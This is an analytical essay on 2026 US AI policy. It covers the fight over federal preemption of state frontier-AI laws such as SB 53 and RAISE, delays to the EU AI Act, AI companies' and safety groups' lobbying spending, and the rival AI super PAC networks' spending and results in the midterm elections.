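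The draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The company has some reason to want a judge involved after June's export controls on its models, and critics of the AI Kill Switch Act have similar worries about unchecked shutdown powers. But a hearing that takes weeks would do little to stop a model that is already causing harm. Letting the department act first and requiring a court to review the order within days would protect developers without delaying action to protect the public.

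### The case against early rules

Industry groups object most to having many different rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He told a December panel that such conflicts cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He says he wants a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

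His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own productivity assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, most of which concern subjects such as chatbots and hiring. SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the burden on small businesses is a weak argument against that law.

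The argument that early laws aim at the wrong thing applies better to frontier rules. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may soon need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while many harmless ones may need more. If a statute sets that threshold, the legislature has to pass another statute to change it. Safety advocates can propose letting a regulator update the threshold, but companies would then face rules that can change without a vote. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises a different doubt, shared by many safety advocates, about whether transparency is enough to control the risks.

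The European Union's AI Act shows both problems. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, mainly to regulate AI by its use, in areas such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The act began taking effect in stages in 2024, but the technical standards that companies needed for high-risk uses were late, and the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

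Opponents can fairly say that Europe enacted this law before anyone knew how to comply with it. But the proposal left the rules on the most capable general-purpose models largely unchanged. Those rules had applied since August 2025 and are closest to what safety advocates want. They mostly require developers to document their models, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Like SB 53, they require practices that some companies had already adopted.

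### Does a modest law open the way or close it?

Some advocates accept a weak law because they hope to strengthen it later, while others refuse because they fear legislators will then consider the problem solved. Hashim made this latter argument against Anthropic's draft, which he thought could "slam" the policy window shut.

The state laws support the hopeful view so far. New York and Illinois adopted frontier laws after California, and Illinois added outside audits. California legislators had dropped audits from SB 53, but they took up a related idea within a year, and Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluators and auditors in September 2026. DLA Piper's lawyers found that the June federal draft drew on the state laws, so SB 53 also gave federal drafters a model. But AI became much more prominent over the same period, and legislators might have gone just as far without SB 53.

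The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence for either side. It shows that advocates can ask for a lot, lose, and still get a smaller law, SB 53, a year later. Perhaps the controversy helped by making transparency requirements look moderate. Nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed something stronger than SB 53 if advocates had held out for another year.

A state law leaves other states and Congress free to act, but a federal law with preemption does not. Suppose, using invented scores, that a strong federal law would give 100 points of protection, a modest one 30, and the existing state laws 20. If advocates hold out and have a 20% chance of getting the strong law later, they can expect 36 points on average. A modest law that cancels the state laws does better only if it leaves at least a 9% chance of the strong one. If the state laws are worth 30 points instead, any drop in the chance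 of the strong law makes the modest law worse than holding out. If they are worth 20 but the modest law leaves them in place, for a combined 40 points, passing it is better than holding out even if no stronger law ever follows.

The strength of a bill's duties may matter less than whether states or a regulator can add to them later. A modest federal floor with a regulator that can raise its standards allows both without going back to Congress. Anthropic's draft would have prevented both. Three years of preemption would have blocked the states temporarily, though Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

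Those who want to hold out can point to how much the federal bills improved between June and December. In June a bipartisan bill had to offer broad preemption. By December none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, and two of them would give the government binding control over which models companies may release. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own framework to Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Advocates who rejected the June draft benefited from an election and a summer of incidents they could not have counted on. If Republicans had kept the House and the hacks had not happened, the June draft might now look like a missed opportunity.

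The improved bills are also harder to enact. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Democrats need four Republican senators even to reach a final vote. Preemption was the main concession Democrats could offer for those votes and the president's signature. Industry-funded super PACs also want preemption, so giving it up is politically riskier for a Republican.

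A narrower trade might still be possible. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a September conference that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena). Congress could require those first, set a date after which the commerce secretary must issue binding standards, and preempt only state rules that a company cannot obey along with the federal ones. That would give Schruers relief from direct conflicts and leave SB 53 and RAISE in place. It would not give companies the single set of national rules they have asked for since 2025, so they might prefer to wait for a friendlier Congress.

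## Lobbying budgets, access and election spending

AI companies that dislike the bills now before Congress can wait for one they like better, because they can pay lobbyists every year and their executives and investors can help elect the next members. Safety groups have much smaller lobbying budgets, but their side spent at least as much as its opponents in the 2026 elections.

### Federal lobbying

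Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of the year. Over nine months, Anthropic therefore spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.75 million.

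Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that six large companies paid 324 lobbyists from April to June, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet, which owns Google, had 111 of them and Meta had 86.

Safety groups report spending far less. The consultancy Allegiance Strategies (2026) disclosed receiving $30,000 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity, for the same quarter and listed one lobbyist. Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to a major funder of AI safety work, but neither report listed a lobbying subject.

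| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $220,000, subject unstated |
| American Security Fund | $30,000 |

The Future of Life Institute's lobbying filings total about $450,000 for all years up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Meta spends that much on lobbying in a week, though across all the issues it lobbies on.

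Some safety groups have well-connected lobbyists. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Jeffrey Starr gives its subject as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It lists seven lobbyists, including two former congressmen and a former aide to Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter also lists seven.

Most AI lobbying is corporate. In *Generative Influence* (2026), Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the pairings between a lobbyist and a client. The other 18% includes universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so the share working on catastrophic risk must be much smaller.

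### What the filings leave out

Organisations estimate their spending to the nearest $10,000 and can choose among three accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definitions in the lobbying law, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which also covers some state and grassroots lobbying. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' combined spending for July to September at about $7.5 million, although the amounts they reported add up to $5.79 million. The accounting methods can't explain this gap, although Infobae says they do, because they don't change the sum of three reported numbers. The watchdog may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

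A lobbying filing names the bills an organisation discussed but not whether it supported them, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show how much the organisation spent on each bill. Anthropic's report covers subjects from children's chatbots to military purchasing. The American Security Fund's report includes several bills from 2023 that expired with the previous Congress, so some entries may be left over from earlier reports.

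The lobbying totals mostly exclude advertising and research grants. They also exclude many conversations between company heads and the president, because federal law doesn't require people to register as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for a client. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both sit on a White House advisory council on AI. That access probably gives a company more influence than another dozen registered lobbyists would.

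Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overstated the case when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists safety standards and export controls among the company's main lobbying subjects, and Anthropic has publicly supported some rules in both areas. But Anthropic also wants a say in how strict safety standards are, as its leaked draft bill showed.

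### Meetings with British ministers

From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and about one with ControlAI, according to a post by lgonza and a co-author, who compiled official disclosures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 meetings with industry and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, and everyone outside industry had 28. The post gives the department's ratio of industry to other voices as 8.7 to 1, but 314 to 28 is about 11 to 1, so the two counts probably use different categories.

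More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, so each had about ten on average. The ratio of a typical company's meetings to ControlAI's is therefore nearer ten to one than 530 to one. ControlAI also mostly lobbied backbench MPs and peers, and MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. The writers, who work with ControlAI, accept that the comparison is not like for like and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

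The disclosures also omit special advisers' meetings, informal contact and the work of companies' in-house lobbyists, so they probably understate industry's access. Ministers largely decide which bills pass, so ControlAI's signatures may have little effect if companies see the relevant minister every month and ControlAI never does.

### What each kind of group may do

American law gives different political powers to different kinds of organisation, so a campaign often sets up several.

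| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Must it name its donors publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Generally no |
| Social-welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Generally no |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited independent spending | Yes |
| Company PAC | Not its purpose | May give limited sums to candidates | Yes |

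Charities can receive tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants, but they face limits on lobbying. Under a test that many charities choose, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million. At most a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. It can spend much more on general education about AI.

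Social-welfare groups have no such ceiling, but donors can't deduct their gifts. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must name the group but usually not the group's donors, so a voter who looks up who funded an advertisement may find only the name of a nonprofit.

In April 2026 Anthropic formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary company PAC funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It can give directly to candidates, but only in small amounts. These donations might help Anthropic's lobbyists get senior people to attend meetings, as the word "donors" did in Kalla and Broockman's trial.

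### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It supports light national rules that override state laws. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it consists of a main super PAC, affiliates for Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission), and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

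Public First, which formed a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules and has a similar structure. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the network. Stewart is also one of the seven lobbyists on the filing about superintelligence.

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two of its races still undecided. By its own count, Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won. Other published totals are lower, mainly because they cover different periods and kinds of spending. They include a CNBC analysis, reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *What AI companies want for the millions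 they’re spending on elections* (2026), and a tracker by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) give later totals.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Rep. Ted Lieu | At least $44 million | The two biggest AI groups, 40 candidates, to the end of June |
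| Tech Oversight Project | More than $54 million | 17 committees, to 12 June |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats |
| NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | Both networks, partly by their own count |

Federal records of independent spending mainly cover advertisements and other work for or against named candidates. A network's own total may also include issue advertisements, staff and state races. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan. Those add up to about $37 million, which leaves $17 million of the $54 million for other activities, including over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

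### Why win rates are misleading

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would probably win anyway. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40% chance. The group could then expect 41 winners even if its money had no effect. If Public First's 17 candidates each had a 60% chance, that group could expect ten. These probabilities are invented, but they match both groups' results.

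The networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Supporting a safe incumbent doesn't change who wins the seat, but it may still be useful because the member will be in office next year and may remember who helped.

The swing to the Democrats makes the win rates even harder to interpret. Stan notes that most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. One was Aaron Flint in Montana, whom American Mission spent $590,428 to support. A network that supported more Democrats would have had a higher win rate in 2026 whatever its policy on AI, but the same choices might have led to a low one in a Republican year.

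Money should matter more in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), a review of 49 field experiments, found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices in general elections. Leading the Future reasoned similarly and concentrated on primaries, where it thought it could raise candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy.

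Public First's best claim to have affected a result is therefore probably Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She won narrowly with more than $1.6 million in support from the network, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody knows how she would have done without it.

### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the group's opening advertisement in November 2025 claimed he would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI and "crush innovation". It also tied his backers to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Popular Information calls that inaccurate; Bores's donors included people from the effective altruism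 movement, which Bankman-Fried had once funded.

By the vote on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Sledge uses federal records to put the total at $21.3 million, slightly below the sum of these figures, perhaps because Public First's estimate includes work that isn't in the records. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly.

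The industry's supporters could fairly say that the author of a major AI law had lost. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But his own side had spent nearly twice as much as the industry did, so being outspent doesn't explain his defeat. Attacks may persuade more voters per dollar than praise does, or the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, leaving other factors to decide the race. Lasher also had the advantage of having once worked for the retiring incumbent, Jerrold Nadler.

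Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. If legislators' only influence were their votes, the industry would have gained very little from its $8 million. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests it may have gained more, because an ally's effort matters as well as their position. Bores had already written a frontier AI law and negotiated it through a legislature, and he would probably have spent more time on the subject than a colleague with similar views.

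Leading the Future stopped him from reaching Congress, but two other authors of state AI laws won House seats with Public First's support. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado will take office in January.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

In the general election, the industry spent more to support Senator Darline Graham than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive race. Graham, a Republican in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

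Reports of spending on her behalf range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lower figure, from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, counts only spending by American Mission. The higher figure also includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million, possibly based on earlier filings.

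The nickname suggests that the industry's support gave Andrews something to campaign against. Bores agrees, saying in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that allying with the worst parts of the industry is "kryptonite for a campaign". But Democrats also won statewide races in Texas, and outside groups tend to spend on a candidate in the last weeks because the race has already become close. The $4.8 million didn't save Graham's Senate seat in a bad year for her party, but her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her. Without it, she might have lost by more or by less.

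Representative Jimmy Gomez's defeat in California is harder to attribute to the national swing, because he lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes candidates supported by the AI industry, spent $300,000 supporting her and much more attacking him. Critics of the industry can evidently campaign against incumbents too, though again nobody can tell whether their money decided the result.

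### The threat of being next

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a Fairshake spokesman. The strategy is to raise a very large sum in public, spend heavily against a few opponents and support friendly candidates in both parties, so that other legislators see what happened and avoid the subject. If the threat works, most of the money can go unspent.

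Fairshake seemed to prove the idea in 2024, when it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had been tough on cryptocurrency, and he lost. The next year Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted, though Trump and Republican leaders also wanted it. But Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, despite the $166 million Fairshake spent on that year's elections.

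Such a threat is most effective when few legislators defy it. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. Suppose each campaign would reduce its target's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If only five members sponsor strong AI bills, each has a 40% chance of being targeted and so loses 4 points on average. If a hundred do, each loses an average of 0.2 points. The network could, however, raise money for more campaigns.

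By that reasoning, it should have been strongest in late 2025, and the best evidence that it worked comes from then. Shortly after the first advertisements against Bores, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering weakening the RAISE Act, and she then weakened it. However, she also had California's lighter law to copy, and companies were objecting to the bill directly.

The threat looked weaker after Bores lost. Members of Congress introduced several frontier AI bills in July, and dozens called for action in September. His defeat mobilised safety advocates and angered many OpenAI employees. Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million gift. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

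Rewarding friendly candidates also had mixed results, since candidates can accept help they never asked for and still follow their voters. Donalds backed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Representative-elect Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

None of this rules out deterrence, which would mainly keep lawmakers from introducing bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network wanted to scare lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", and a member who quietly dropped an AI bill would have little reason to say so. The industry also needs fewer allies than its opponents do, because 41 Senate seats are enough to block a bill, as Leading the Future's spokesman hinted after the election. The network plans to spend again in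 2028.

### Whose interests safety money serves

Critics say the safety side's election money is also AI-company money. Scripps News reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer or early autumn of 2026, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, and many of the company's employees also gave. Space Daily reported in March that David Sacks, while still at the White House, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

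Regulatory capture means an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In one version, Anthropic would support rules it already follows or can easily afford, while a new competitor would struggle to pay for audits and safety staff. Developers of open models, who can't take back models people have downloaded, might be unable to meet the rules.

One reply is that the laws mostly spare small companies. SB 53, for example, places a heavier burden on Anthropic than on a start-up. This is a better reply to the charge about start-ups than to the one about open models, because some open models come from very large companies. Public First also says that the public agrees with it, and the polls support that, but a popular rule can still benefit the company that pays for the campaign.

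Sledge reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. The condition has limited practical effect, because a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. It also makes Public First's accounts harder to follow, since subtracting Anthropic's half of the $80 million leaves $40 million, well short of the $63 million that the network says it put into the midterms. Later gifts, money raised directly by its super PACs, or advertisements that Anthropic doesn't count as election work could explain the difference. As a social-welfare group, Public First Action doesn't have to publish a full list of donors, and neither does Build American AI.

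What the network's leaders ask for is better evidence of independence. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter on minimum terms for a federal law. Anthropic's draft bill fell well short of those terms. So a large donation from Anthropic to one of Carson's organisations did not stop the other from demanding more than the company wanted.

The money may still narrow the debate. NDTV Profit describes both networks as pro-AI and funded largely by technology money. Neither represents people who want frontier development to stop. Public First's donors would probably accept an audit requirement more readily than a ban on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act would be a harder test of Public First's independence, because it would give the government a great deal of control over Anthropic.
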